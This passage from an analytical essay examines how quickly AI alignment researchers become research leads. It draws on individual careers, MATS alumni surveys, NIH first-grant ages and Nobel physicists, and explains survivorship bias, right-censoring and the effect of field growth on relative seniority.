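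| Ramana Kumar | researcher, DeepMind | formal verification lead, Foundation for Verified Software | doctorate, DeepMind | not established |

### What became of the eleven

At least five of the eleven have led alignment research, if supervising a group of fellows counts, as it did for Wentworth. Casper was still a doctoral student in April 2025 but already led a research stream at MATS, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor page for a Singapore government conference. A stream is a set of topics that a mentor offers to fellows and then supervises. He has since finished the doctorate and become an assistant professor of public policy, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. His current stream, described in MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, includes the governance of models whose weights anyone can download, so part of the work he leads is closer to policy than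 to alignment.

Emmons finished his doctorate under Stuart Russell, co-founded FAR.AI and worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. MATS's *Scott Emmons* now lists him as independent. His MATS stream is about better ways for outsiders to evaluate the safety of AI systems. He became independent later in his career than Wentworth, who was independent almost from the day he entered the field.

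Hendrycks co-founded and has directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2018, partway through a doctorate in AI, Turner changed his subject and supervisor to work on safety, much as Rohin Shah did. He later worked at Google DeepMind.

Bajgar's position shows how hard it can be to recognise a lead from public records. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. Many goals can explain the same behaviour, so the method estimates how plausible each one is. Earlier methods of this kind could handle only small problems, and this is the first to learn from raw images. It builds on a method from a 2024 paper, and Bajgar was first author of both papers, so he seems to have a research agenda. But a first author has usually done most of the work on a paper and needn't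 have supervised anyone.

Saunders worked at OpenAI on interpretability and on ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Gizmodo's *William Saunders* reports that he resigned in February 2024. METR's *William Saunders* lists him as a former member of its technical staff, a title that could apply to either a research lead or a contributor.

Gates and Kumar went into other work. Gates had told the interviewer that they shouldn't be considered an AI safety researcher, so it makes no sense to count them as having failed to become a research lead. Gates founded Arkose, a nonprofit that advised experienced machine learning professionals interested in safety. Arkose then announced a new executive director because Gates was moving to FAR.AI. The Org's *Vael Gates* dates the move to about April 2024. Arkose closed in June 2025, and FAR.AI's page *Vael Gates* now lists their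 employer as Humans in Control.

Kumar trained in formal verification, and Gates Cambridge's *Ramana Kumar* lists his doctorate under 2011. He joined DeepMind's safety team in its second round of hiring, but by July 2024 he was presenting a project to verify programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain (Kumar, 2024, *Verifereum*). The Foundation for Verified Software's *Software that cannot fail* now lists him as a board member and the foundation's formal verification lead. He may well direct other people's work there, but that work is not in alignment.

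### Survivorship bias

Among the eleven researchers, having started a doctorate doesn't help to predict who would become an alignment lead. Four of the five known leads had started one, but so had all six of the others, including Gates and Kumar. Someone who studied only the five leads in 2026 couldn't discover this, and the doctorate would look important. Judging a route only by the people who succeeded on it is an error called survivorship bias.

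A sample of eleven people is too small to show how much a doctorate helps, especially since only Wentworth never began one. Any other trait the five leads share also needs to be checked against the people who did not become leads. Successful people often recommend finding a good mentor, but some of the people who later left the field presumably had good mentors too.

The article acknowledges that the eleven aren't a random sample and warns about survivorship bias. All of them knew of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or of the related rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. A reader doubted that doctorates were as common in the field as among the eleven. This reader estimated from staff pages and LinkedIn that one in eight of the research staff at Redwood Research had started a doctorate, as had five in eleven at MIRI and half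 at the Alignment Research Center. Another reader had looked at Anthropic's technical staff some time earlier and found that 12 of 24 had doctorates, mostly in physics and none in machine learning.

More importantly, all eleven had already found a place to do research, so the group excludes people who applied for grants and fellowships in 2020, received none and went back to an ordinary job. Five leads in eleven is therefore probably well above the rate for everyone who tried, even though more than five of the eleven may be leads.

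### Right-censoring

In early 2022 Casper was a student, and nothing on record shows him leading a group. A study that ended then would have had no date for when he became a lead, but it would have been wrong to conclude that he never became one. Data are right-censored when observation stops before the event has happened, so we know only that the wait is longer than the time observed. Bajgar, Saunders and Turner may be in this position now, unless they have already led something that the follow-up missed.

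Leaving these people out makes the time to become a lead look shorter than it is, sometimes much shorter. In a hypothetical field, 100 people entered six years ago and another 300 entered two years ago. Nobody leaves, and each year one in ten of those who aren't yet leads becomes one.

| Year after entry | People not yet leading at the start of the year | New leads during the year |
|---|---|---|
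| 1 | 400 | 40 |
| 2 | 360 | 36 |
| 3 | 81 | 8 |
| 4 | 73 | 7 |
| 5 | 66 | 7 |
| 6 | 59 | 6 |

Of the 100 people who entered the field first, 53 still aren't leads after six years, so the typical person takes more than six years. The field's 104 current leads took 2.3 years on average, but this average is far too low because it omits those 53 people. It also includes 76 people who became leads in their first two years, most of whom joined too recently to have taken longer.

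If Stephen McAleese's rough estimates are right, the number of people in technical AI safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of those in the field in 2025 had been there for three years or less. Any of them who already led research had become leads within that time. The average time to become a lead, taken across everyone leading in 2025, would therefore have been low even if promotion had become slower.

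The remedy is to divide each year's new leads by the number of people who were still waiting when the year began. In the example this gives 40 out of 400, then 36 out of 360, then 8 out of 81, or about one in ten each year, which is the correct rate. Each year, then, 0.9 of those still waiting don't become leads, so the share still waiting after six years is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. This is called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It counts the 300 newcomers only for the two years for which we have data, so nobody has to guess whether they will become leads later.

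The method assumes that people who are no longer tracked would have progressed like those who still are. That is reasonable for someone who entered recently, but it is a poor assumption for Kumar, because treating him as censored in 2024 would mean assuming he was still on his way to leading alignment research. It is better to record a move to other work as a separate outcome, and to report how many people are leading, contributing or doing something else after, say, five years.

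The careers of Perez, Wentworth and the other well-known leads show that someone can become a lead within about three years of entering the field. A newcomer estimating their own wait also needs to know how many people who entered at the same time aren't leading yet.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

Fellowships are a better source of complete groups because the organisers know everyone who took part. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), written for MATS, reports on a survey of alumni from the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. In the first half of 2024, 72 alumni (46%) responded, which implies a total of about 157. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40%, and a doctorate for 20%.

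Of the alumni who answered, 78% were doing alignment research (49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently). The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't answer were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

Small errors also matter with so few respondents. MATS first reported that 7% were working to make AI more capable. It later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person, because the original figure had included people who were outside the scope of the report or had answered too late.

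None of these figures measure leadership. The category for jobs and internships includes both interns and heads of teams. It would cover one respondent who was about to pause a doctorate and join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, and another who was doing research, mentoring and building a team at their own organisation. The second may already have been a research lead.

The 29% who were working independently are also hard to interpret, because the category could cover both someone with a year's grant, who may be fully independent, and someone living on savings between applications, who is much less so. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and had found short-term grants too stressful. Nearly two fifths of all respondents said job recommendations would help, a high share given that more than three quarters already worked in the field.

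The survey's best evidence of leadership comes from an open question about other results of the fellowship. MATS names four organisations that respondents connected with the fellowship: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. If one respondent from each was directing research, at least 4 of the 72, or about 6%, had become leads within roughly two years of their fellowship. This is a very rough minimum, because a founder may run the organisation and leave the research to somebody else, and respondents who had started leading at an existing organisation had no particular reason to mention it.

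About one in ten alumni said that the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. 82% called their peers a significant part of the fellowship's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. These are opinions about what would have happened without the fellowship, and people who enjoyed a programme may overrate it. Some respondents did describe drawbacks, such as learning engineering skills more slowly than they would have in their old job.

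### The 2025 survey

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. The available analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, has no named author and isn't on MATS's website, although it appears to come from a review of how MATS selects its fellows. The analysis contradicts itself, so an account from MATS would be useful, but MATS doesn't seem to have published one.

Its table covers 106 of the respondents and shows 83% to 100% of each cohort working at AI safety organisations, or about 95% when weighted by cohort size. The text below the table gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also shows about 81% working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, including all 18 respondents from the latest cohort. Most respondents would therefore have to be in both categories. That is possible if the analyst counted Anthropic as a safety organisation, but it could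 equally be a coding mistake.

The table and text also conflict on what helped alumni most. The text puts connections and a stronger CV first and says that respondents mentioned skills less often, but the table shows skills with the most mentions (32), followed by CVs (30) and connections (24). Until MATS publishes its own figures, it is safer not to rely on the employment rates.

One pattern in the table does make sense, because earlier cohorts had had more time to finish a paper. Of the 20 respondents whose last cohort was the fourth or fifth, 17 had published something since the fellowship, compared with only 12 of the 33 from the eighth. This gap is not evidence that the fellowship had got much worse, because the data are right-censored. Leading a team usually takes longer than publishing a first paper, so the same problem would be worse in a comparison of how many alumni from each cohort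 had become leads.

### What a survey of leadership would have to ask

A survey could measure the path to leadership with a few questions about dates. Respondents would report when they began their first full-time or funded alignment work and how much research they had done before that. They would also report when they first chose the question for their main project themselves, when they first supervised another person's research, and how long that supervision lasted. Asking who controls their funding, and for how long, would distinguish independence from working alone.

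The survey should also ask whether people want to lead. Some good contributors don't, and Gates never set out to. Without this question, the results wouldn't distinguish researchers who don't want to manage anyone from those who can't find an opening.

Who answers a survey matters as much as what it asks, so the organisers would have to contact every participant each year and look up public records for those who don't reply. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni had gone to the large labs, MATS replied that it was already researching where each of them worked and would publish this separately. Finding out whom each person supervises as well would take more work, but a short email could answer that in many cases where a staff page doesn't. The interviewer of the eleven researchers also thought a larger quantitative survey would be useful, but had no plans for one and was wary of tiring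 safety researchers with questionnaires.

Including rejected applicants would make the results even more informative. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, about 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 programme, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. Many of the roughly 480 rejected at the last stage must be nearly as promising as those who got in. If a similar share of them were leading research five years later, the fellows' success would be mostly due to who they were when they applied. A much smaller share would be good evidence that the fellowship had shortened the path.

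A first version of the survey could already cover the roughly 157 alumni of the first four programmes, without waiting until 2031. They are now between three and five years past their fellowship. Adam Gleave thinks learning to lead takes about five years, so their answers could begin to test his estimate.

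## Biomedicine and quantum physics: how older sciences produced leaders

Nobody has yet followed whole groups of alignment researchers long enough to say when they usually start to lead. Biomedicine has much better records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, tracks how old scientists are when they win their first R01-equivalent grant, the standard marker of independence in that field. Physics is useful because very young people did much of its most important work in the 1920s, while physicists were replacing the foundations of their subject.

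### The age of a first NIH grant

An R01 typically pays for five years of a scientist's research programme, and NIH treats several similar awards as equivalent. The average R01 in 2011 had a budget of $408,600. According to *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, most American scientists need a grant of about this size to set up a laboratory, and many universities require one for tenure. A scientist who wins an R01 can choose their own questions and hire people to work on them.

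In August 2026, NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* reported a median age at first award of about 42 in every fiscal year from 2021 to 2025. For scientists with a PhD, who win about three quarters of these first grants, the median was 41 every year. Physicians are a few years older when they win their first, probably because of their clinical training.

| First R01-equivalent award, fiscal year 2025 | Scientists | Median age |
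|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,735 | 42 |
| PhD | 1,204 | 41 |
| MD | 283 | 43 |
| MD and PhD | 171 | 45 |
| DP2 (New Innovator Award) | 41 | 37 |
| DP5 (Early Independence Award) | 12 | 34 |

The DP5 is for scientists who are ready to be independent soon after their doctorate, without the usual postdoctoral years. In 2025 its recipients were eight years younger than the typical first-time grantee. But NIH gives only about a dozen a year, to people selected for being unusually ready. The awards show that some scientists can run a laboratory at 34, but not how many others could have done so.

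The alignment researchers whose ages are on record became leads well before 34. Neel Nanda took over his team at about 24, and Marius Hobbhahn was 26 or 27 when he co-founded Apollo Research. They were two of the fastest of the seven to become leads, so it is fairer to compare them with the DP5 recipients than with the median biomedical scientist.

Part of the gap comes from using the first R01 to mark independence, since a new professor usually runs a laboratory for a while before winning one. *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023) cites an average age of 37½ to 40, depending on the degree, for newly hired medical school professors in the 2000s, when first-time NIH grantees averaged about 42. Counting from the appointment would make biomedical leads two to four and a half years younger, but still considerably older than the DP5 recipients.

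### Why biomedical scientists wait longer than they used to

*The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) gives the average age of first-time NIH grantees as 35.7 in 1980 and 41.6 in 2008. NIH (2008) gives 42.6 for 2007, and the difference may come from changes in how NIH defines a first-time investigator. By either figure, most of the rise had happened by 2008. Among PhDs, the average was 42.4 in 2011, according to *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*, and 42.1 in 2025.

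*Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce* (Antman, Gorelik and colleagues, 2021) covers the largest part of NIH. Among scientists with a PhD who won their first R01 there, the median time from degree to award doubled, from 6 years in 1990 to 12 in 2016. They were only slightly older when they got the degree, so almost all of the increase in their age at first award came afterwards. About two thirds of the added time passed before they first applied for an R01, while they held postdoctoral posts, looked for jobs and set up laboratories. The rest passed between the first application and the first award.

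One proposed cause is competition for permanent posts. Matthews and colleagues report that 55% of US bioscience doctorates had a tenure-track post within six years in 1973, but only 15% in 2006. Between 1981 and 2006, the number of postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences nearly tripled, from 5,200 to 14,450, while full-time faculty posts in biology grew by just over half. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) links this to a long-standing assumption that research funding would keep growing. NIH's budget doubled around the turn of the century, universities expanded, and far more scientists ended up seeking grants than later budgets could support.

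Older grant holders also stayed longer. In 1994, US universities had to stop making professors retire at a fixed age. At the National Cancer Institute, the number of applicants aged 65 to 69 grew eightfold between 1990 and 2016, while the number aged 35 to 39 stayed flat. Reviewers don't seem to have favoured the older applicants, since Antman and colleagues found similar funding rates at every age. A professor who stays on also occupies a post that a younger scientist might have had. The doubling of the budget didn't solve this, and Antman and colleagues conclude that it mostly helped people who already had independent positions.

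It is difficult to tell how much of the longer wait is training and how much is queueing for a job. Postdoctoral researchers may stay longer because they have more to learn or because there are no jobs, and Antman and colleagues had no separate dates for the stages before a first application. Queueing can also raise the standard for being ready, even if the job itself hasn't become harder. According to an argument quoted in a review of age and science on the blog Nintil, a university has little reason to hire someone after a few years of postdoctoral work when it could have someone with several more years and many more publications. Queueing probably explains a good deal of the delay, given how far the number of postdoctoral researchers outpaced the number of posts.

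The median age also leaves out everyone who never wins a grant, so it barely changed between 2023 and 2025 even though becoming independent got much harder. The number of first-time awardees fell from 2,465 to 1,735, while their median age stayed at 42. NIH reports the same pattern for early stage investigators, who are within ten years of their last degree or clinical training. Their funding rate fell from 29.8% to 18.9%, probably in part because NIH began paying for more grants in full at the start and could afford fewer of them. Their median age at award rose only from 39 to 40.

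Waiting also lowers the odds of funding. NIH gives priority to early stage investigators, and first-time applicants past the ten-year limit for that status had a funding rate of 10% in 2025. At the National Cancer Institute, the share of new PhD investigators who had won their first R01 within ten years of the degree fell from 65% in 1996–2002 to 46% in 2010–2016.

### Computer science doctorates

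Most alignment research is closer to computer science than to biology, so the length of a computer science doctorate is a more useful comparison. *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, from the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), covers people who earned a US doctorate in 2024. The median time to a computer science doctorate was 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree, and the median age at completion was 30.5. About 70% of recipients had earned a master's, which helps explain the gap between 5.7 and 8.0 years.

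Rohin Shah's six years were therefore about normal, even though he changed subject, and Ethan Perez's roughly four years were quick. The median covers only people who finished, not those who left early, such as Daniel Ziegler and Josh Engels.

Computer scientists don't usually spend long as postdoctoral researchers either. Matthews and colleagues report that 1.7% of academic doctorate holders in computer science held such posts in 2006, compared with 13.4% in the life sciences. A computer scientist who finishes a PhD at the median age and leads a team two years later, roughly as Perez did, would be about 32 or 33. The typical PhD with a first R01 is about eight years older, and much of that difference comes from the additional postdoctoral years. Alignment researchers who lead in their early thirties may therefore do so as much because they come from computer science as because their own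 field is young.

### Young physicists

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) studied the 525 people who won Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine up to 2008. They used biographies and histories of science to date each laureate's prize-winning work, which may have come decades before the prize.

Before 1905, people under 30 did about a fifth of the prize-winning work in all three fields, and people under 40 did well over half. Work by people under 30 became very rare in all three over the rest of the century, although in physics it first became more common. The share of prize-winning physics done by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share done by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934. By 2000, the share done by 40 had fallen to 19%. These percentages come from smoothed curves, because 182 physics laureates spread over more than a century average fewer than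 two a year.

The peaks roughly coincide with the creation of quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and light behave at the scale of atoms. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he worked out the first full version of it in 1925. Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac were similarly young when they did their prize-winning work, at 25 and 26. Jones and Weinberg mention that both Dirac and Einstein suggested a physicist had little left to contribute by 30.

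It would be natural to conclude that physics simply suits the young. But lasting differences between the three fields account for only 2.5% of the variation in laureates' ages, while changes over time within the fields account for 12.3%. Physicists were the youngest of the three groups over the whole period and the oldest after 1985, when they averaged 50. (Most of the variation has nothing to do with field or date, because individuals differ a great deal.)

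Jones and Weinberg then looked at what else changed in physics at about the same time.

| In physics | Peak year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prize-winning work by age 30 | 1923 | 1905–1942 |
| Share of prize-winning work by age 40 | 1934 | 1924–1944 |
| Share of prize-winning work with an important theoretical part | 1933 | 1925–1942 |
| Share of laureates with their highest degree by age 25 | 1911 | 1886–1936 |
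| Tendency of leading papers to cite recent work | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

For the last row, they took the 100 most-cited physics papers of each year, measured the average age of their references, and compared it with the average in other sciences. All five measures rose and then fell. The timing of early degrees is very uncertain, though, with an interval 50 years wide.

Jones and Weinberg also fitted a simple equation to individual laureates in all three fields:

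age at prize-winning work ≈ 31.9 + 0.304 × age at highest degree − 4.4 if the work was theoretical

A theorist who earned a doctorate at 25 would be expected to do prize-winning work at about 35, and an experimenter who earned one at 30 would be expected to do it at about 41. Being a theorist accounts for 4.4 years of that six-year difference, and the earlier doctorate accounts for 1.5. Laureates who finished their doctorates five years earlier therefore took about three and a half years longer after the degree to make their discovery. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and finishing five years earlier could plausibly bring the discovery forward by anywhere from half a year to two and a half years.

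For alignment, this suggests that cutting a doctorate short brings good work forward by much less than the time saved, which fits Ziegler's career. The equation can't predict what happens to people who never start a doctorate, such as Nanda and Chris Olah, because 98% of the laureates had one. The equation may also overstate the gain, because laureates who finished young were perhaps quicker at everything. In that case, a shorter course would bring a slower student's good work forward by less than 1.5 years.

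### The burden of knowledge

Jones suggested in 2009 that scientists might start contributing later because they first have to learn what others have already found out, an idea he called the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, each generation has more to learn, so it either trains for longer or specialises in a smaller part of the subject. Specialists then have to work in teams to cover what one person used to know.

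Jones reports in *As Science Evolves* that the number of journal articles published worldwide grew by about 5.5% a year. If a person can learn the contents of only a fixed number of articles, the share of the literature they know halves every 12 or 13 years. This surely exaggerates the problem, since most articles contain nothing that a newcomer needs, and textbooks condense much of the rest. The review on Nintil argues that academic learning is also full of inefficiencies, and that better reviews and study tools could shorten it.

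A new theory can reduce how much students must learn by making old knowledge less useful. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, then a central part of physics. Within about four years, he developed matrix mechanics and the uncertainty principle. If physicists could succeed without the old material, students could reach the research frontier sooner.

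The citations partly support this interpretation. Young physicists may have cited newer papers than their elders did, so Jones and Weinberg also followed individual researchers over time. Established physicists also turned to more recent work, with a peak in about 1920. This suggests that the useful knowledge had changed, not just the people.

A reader of the online essay *against the burden of knowledge* objected that whoever develops a new theory has to master the old one, if only to explain why the new one is better, so only later generations get to skip anything. Heisenberg is at least a partial counterexample. He needed some classical physics, because matrix mechanics took over much of the structure of classical mechanics, but he could leave out a lot of the rest.

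The shift towards theory and the lighter burden of knowledge are separate explanations, although both probably helped. Theorists can do much of their work by deduction, while experimenters draw more on accumulated knowledge. But Jones and Weinberg found that theorists and experimenters each became younger early in the century and older afterwards, so a shift towards theory can't fully explain the pattern. They add that they haven't identified causes, and that changes in scientific institutions may also have mattered.

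### Making a discovery and leading a group

Jones and Weinberg measured when people made discoveries, which can happen long before anyone puts them in charge. Carol Greider shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in medicine for work that she began publishing as a graduate student of about 24. A grant to her supervisor, Elizabeth Blackburn, funded the work. By the definitions used for alignment careers, Greider was a research contributor at the time, or at most the junior partner in setting the work's direction.

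Matthews and colleagues identified 96 people who won a Nobel Prize for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010, and 57% of them had published that work at a younger age than the average first-time NIH grantee of the same year. They could establish who funded the work for 45 of the American laureates. Sixteen of the 45 had no NIH grant of their own for the early work, and seven of those 16 worked on a grant in someone else's name.

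Matthews and colleagues worry that NIH keeps its most creative people waiting. The same figures also show that many laureates did their most important work without being in charge. Matthews and colleagues suggest this can be an advantage because a young scientist in someone else's laboratory has fewer people to manage and fewer grant applications to write, and can use the supervisor's equipment. Similarly, in alignment, Evan Hubinger wrote his 2019 paper years before he led a lasting team.

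So the physicists of the 1920s are evidence about how soon someone can make an important contribution, but much weaker evidence about how soon someone can supervise other people well, hire them, or notice that their project is going nowhere.

Laureates are also a very small and unusual sample. The Nobel committees don't give prizes to the dead, so a scientist who does great work at 60 has less time to receive one than a scientist who does it at 25. The review on Nintil describes two studies by Li and colleagues, who found that laureates' prize-winning work comes earlier in their careers than chance would predict, while the rest of their important work doesn't. They attribute the difference to the rule against posthumous prizes.

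The rule applied throughout the century, so it can't easily explain why prize-winning work by young physicists became more common and then less common. But it may distort the most recent figures. Jones and Weinberg could count work from the 1990s only if it had won by 2008. Some prizes for that decade's physics came later, and the people still alive to collect them are more likely to have been young when they did the work. The true average age for recent physics is therefore probably below 50. The review on Nintil quotes another estimate, of 42 for prize-winning physics since 1995, which may differ because it groups the laureates differently.

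### Early peaks and people who drop out

Laureates nearly all had long careers. Yu and colleagues, who include Weinberg, studied ordinary scientists as well, using 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. Citations rose and then fell when they compared articles by authors at different career stages, but fell steadily from the start of the career when they compared each author's later articles with the same author's earlier ones. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* (2022) puts the drop for the average researcher at between a half and two thirds.

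The simple comparison hides this decline because less successful scientists leave. Suppose three people start out together, and one writes papers that get 40 citations each while the other two get 10, for an average of 20. Twenty years later, the first gets 20 citations a paper and the other two have quit. The average is still 20, although the only person left has declined by half. This is survivorship bias again, and here it makes experience look more valuable than it is.

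Yu and colleagues also tracked people's roles. In biomedicine, the last author of a paper usually runs the laboratory where the first author works. After allowing for differences between individuals, articles by the least experienced last authors received 14 more citations than those by the most experienced. For first authors, the gap was 19. The result for last authors is the closest thing here to direct evidence on early leadership. Scientists produced better-cited work when they had only recently begun to lead than they did later.

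This doesn't mean a funder should promote beginners at random, because the scientists who led early had already persuaded somebody to give them a laboratory. Yu and colleagues point out that the average young scientist is less able than the average older one, because the weaker members of the older generation have already left research. Gerald Marschke, one of those colleagues, told Ohio State University that funders who back the young "may not be supporting the very best researchers".

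Scientists may also keep their ability even as their average citations fall. Yu and colleagues found that the number of articles a scientist publishes peaks 21 to 25 years into their career, and that the quality of their best work changes little over time. The average may fall because older leads put their names on more middling papers, many written with students. But the decline remained when Yu and colleagues allowed for how many articles each person published, so extra papers with students can't be the only reason. Older scientists also used fewer new concepts and cited older work. Still, a decline over several decades has limited relevance to whether someone should start leading an alignment team at 26 or at 31.

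### How far alignment resembles the physics of the 1920s

Alignment resembles early quantum physics most in how little newcomers such as Hubinger and Ziegler had to read. Newcomers to physics had less to read because a new theory had made some of the field's centuries of results less useful, whereas alignment hadn't accumulated much. Alignment papers would look very up to date by Jones and Weinberg's measure, but so would papers in any new field, because there is nothing old to cite.

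This difference affects how long the advantage will last. In a new field, there is more to learn with every year of publications, and alignment is growing quickly. The closer parallel to quantum mechanics may be in machine learning, where large language models have made many older methods less important. An alignment researcher can now do good work on these models without knowing much about what came before them. If another kind of system replaced language models, today's experienced researchers would lose part of their lead in the same way.

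Alignment resembles physics less closely in its reliance on theory. Early alignment research was largely conceptual, as Hubinger's paper was, but most of the teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo now run experiments on real models. Physics was also less theoretical than its reputation suggests. Even at the peak in 1933, only 46% of its prize-winning work had an important theoretical part.

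The 4.4 years that separate theorists from experimenters may not carry over to alignment. An experiment on a language model can take hours or days, and a beginner with some programming skill can run one on a rented computer. This is much quicker and easier than building a physics apparatus or breeding laboratory animals. Young researchers may therefore be at little disadvantage in small experiments, though for large ones they depend on an employer with the computing power and engineers, as Hubinger did.

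Quantum physicists could also find out quickly whether a new idea was right, which alignment researchers mostly can't. They compared its predictions with precise measurements of the light that atoms give off. If the measurements showed that a 23-year-old with no reputation was correct, older colleagues had to take notice. In alignment, a test can take years to arrive, as it did for Hubinger's argument about deception. When experiments can't settle whether an idea is right, a young researcher has to rely on the judgment of busy senior people to get money or a team.

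## What shortened and lengthened the alignment careers

Seven alignment researchers have careers dated well enough to compare. They began leading a team between about six months and eight years after entering the field.

| | Route | Years from first degree to leading | Years from entry to leading | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Perez | doctorate, then Anthropic | 3 to 5½ from the start of his doctorate | up to 2½–5½ | both at about the same time, with a grant in 2021 |
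| Rohin Shah | doctorate, then Google DeepMind | up to 11 from the start of his doctorate | up to about 8 | independence, as a doctoral student |
| Chris Olah | company labs | no degree | 3 to 4 | independence, in 2012 |
| Neel Nanda | company labs | about 3 | 2 to 3 | independence, just before DeepMind |
| John Wentworth | grants | about 9 | about 3 | independence, in 2019 |
| Evan Hubinger | nonprofit, then Anthropic | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | independence, in 2019 |
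| Marius Hobbhahn | founded a nonprofit during his doctorate | about 3 from the start of his doctorate | ½ to 1½ | independence, in 2022 |

Three of these careers look shorter than they were because the count starts at the doctorate. Hobbhahn did a master's first, which probably adds at least a couple of years. Wentworth's figure counts leading a summer team of fellows as leading research, and by that standard Hubinger was leading about two years after entry.

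Six of the seven were independent before they led anyone, and Perez seems to have done both at once. Daniel Ziegler's career was closer to the order people often imagine, in which a contributor works on other people's questions for years, gets promoted, and only then chooses their own. He took about five years to lead. His is only one career, though, and independence may be a sign of ability as much as a form of training, since funders and supervisors give the most freedom to people they already think highly of.

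Most of the seven also had an experienced researcher criticising their ideas early on. Wentworth had the least of this, but even he got detailed replies from senior people on a forum. All seven entered the field when it was very small. This is partly a selection effect, since someone who entered in 2025 could hardly have a long record of leading research by now.

The careers differ most in what the researchers did before entering the field. Wentworth, a former data scientist, was one of the quicker researchers to become a lead counting from entry, but one of the slowest counting from his degree. Hobbhahn was about two years into a doctorate when he entered. So the short times from entry don't show that someone can learn the whole job in a year or two.

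### Growth and relative seniority

If a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, then t years ago it was smaller by a factor of (1+g)^t. Everyone who was in the field at that time now has at least t years' experience, and they make up (1+g)^(−t) of today's field.

| Growth per year | Share with at least 4 years' experience | Years needed to be in the more experienced half |
|---|---|---|
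| 5% | 82% | 14 |
| 21% | 47% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 41% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.7 |

The best recent estimates of annual growth in AI safety are between 21% and 26%. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits an exponential curve to the years since 2010 and gets 21% for technical staff and 24% for organisations. Growth was slow in the first decade of that period, but his estimates double between 2022 and 2025, which implies about 26% a year. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* gives 25% for people working in safety research. The two sources aren't independent, because Kidd supplied some of McAleese's data on organisations, but 25% is a reasonable figure to use.

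McAleese counts people at organisations that work on AI safety, as one reader pointed out. The reader, who works on technical safety at a university, thought the count missed many academics there and at Chinese research institutes. Including them would raise the total, but would change the growth rate only if their numbers grew faster or slower than everyone else's. Another reader thought growth was already levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, before some of that year's organisations existed.

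At 25% annual growth, a researcher needs only about three years to have more experience than half the field, and 41% of researchers have at least four years' experience. That share falls to 27% if a tenth of the people at every level also leave each year and newcomers both replace them and supply the growth. In US biology, by contrast, full-time faculty posts grew by just over half between 1981 and 2006, or less than 2% a year. If nobody had left, about 93% of biology professors would have had at least four years' experience, and a new professor would have been junior to nearly everyone for a long time.

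Parts of alignment have grown much faster than 25% a year. Wiblin's rough figures for interpretability, 10 people in 2020 and 200 in 2025, imply growth of about 82% a year. At that rate, someone with two years' experience would be among the most experienced 30%. Nanda had roughly that much experience when he took over his team, but nearly a third of the subfield would have had at least as much.

Growth inside companies has a similar effect. Kidd writes that the companies building the most advanced models have been growing two- to threefold a year. At a company that doubles every year, someone who has stayed for two years has been there longer than three quarters of their colleagues.

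All this measures rank, not skill. A researcher with four years' experience hasn't learned more just because many people joined the field after them. They may have learned less, since the few experienced people in a fast-growing field have more newcomers to look after. Growth does shorten the wait for a lead post. Each new team needs a lead, and employers must choose from the people available, so some researchers start leading earlier than they would in a slower field. A few will turn out to be ready, as Nanda was, but those who weren't are less likely to describe the experience in interviews.

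The advantage also depends on growth continuing. If the field's growth slowed permanently to 5% a year, a newcomer would eventually need 14 years instead of three to reach the more experienced half of the field. Biomedical scientists went through something like this when their budgets stopped doubling. In alignment, people who enter just before a slowdown are most at risk, because they would have planned their careers around promotions that no longer came.

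### How often a researcher gets feedback

The skills a lead needs take different amounts of time to learn. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda ranked them by how quickly a person finds out whether they got something right. The waiting times in the table below are his. The last column is a rough count of how many attempts a person could make in about 1,000 working days, or four years, working on one at a time.

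| What the researcher has to get right | When they find out | Chances in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Code | minutes or hours | thousands |
| Design of an experiment | days to weeks | 100 to 500 |
| Direction within a project | weeks, maybe months | 15 to 50 |
| Choice of project | months | 4 to 16 |

Four years is therefore plenty of time to become a good programmer and probably enough to become a good experimenter. But a researcher who spends six months on each project chooses only eight in that time, and can't easily tell from eight results which choices were good and which were lucky. A contributor may choose none, because somebody else sets the projects. The best explanation for why the seven were independent so early is probably that they started choosing projects sooner.

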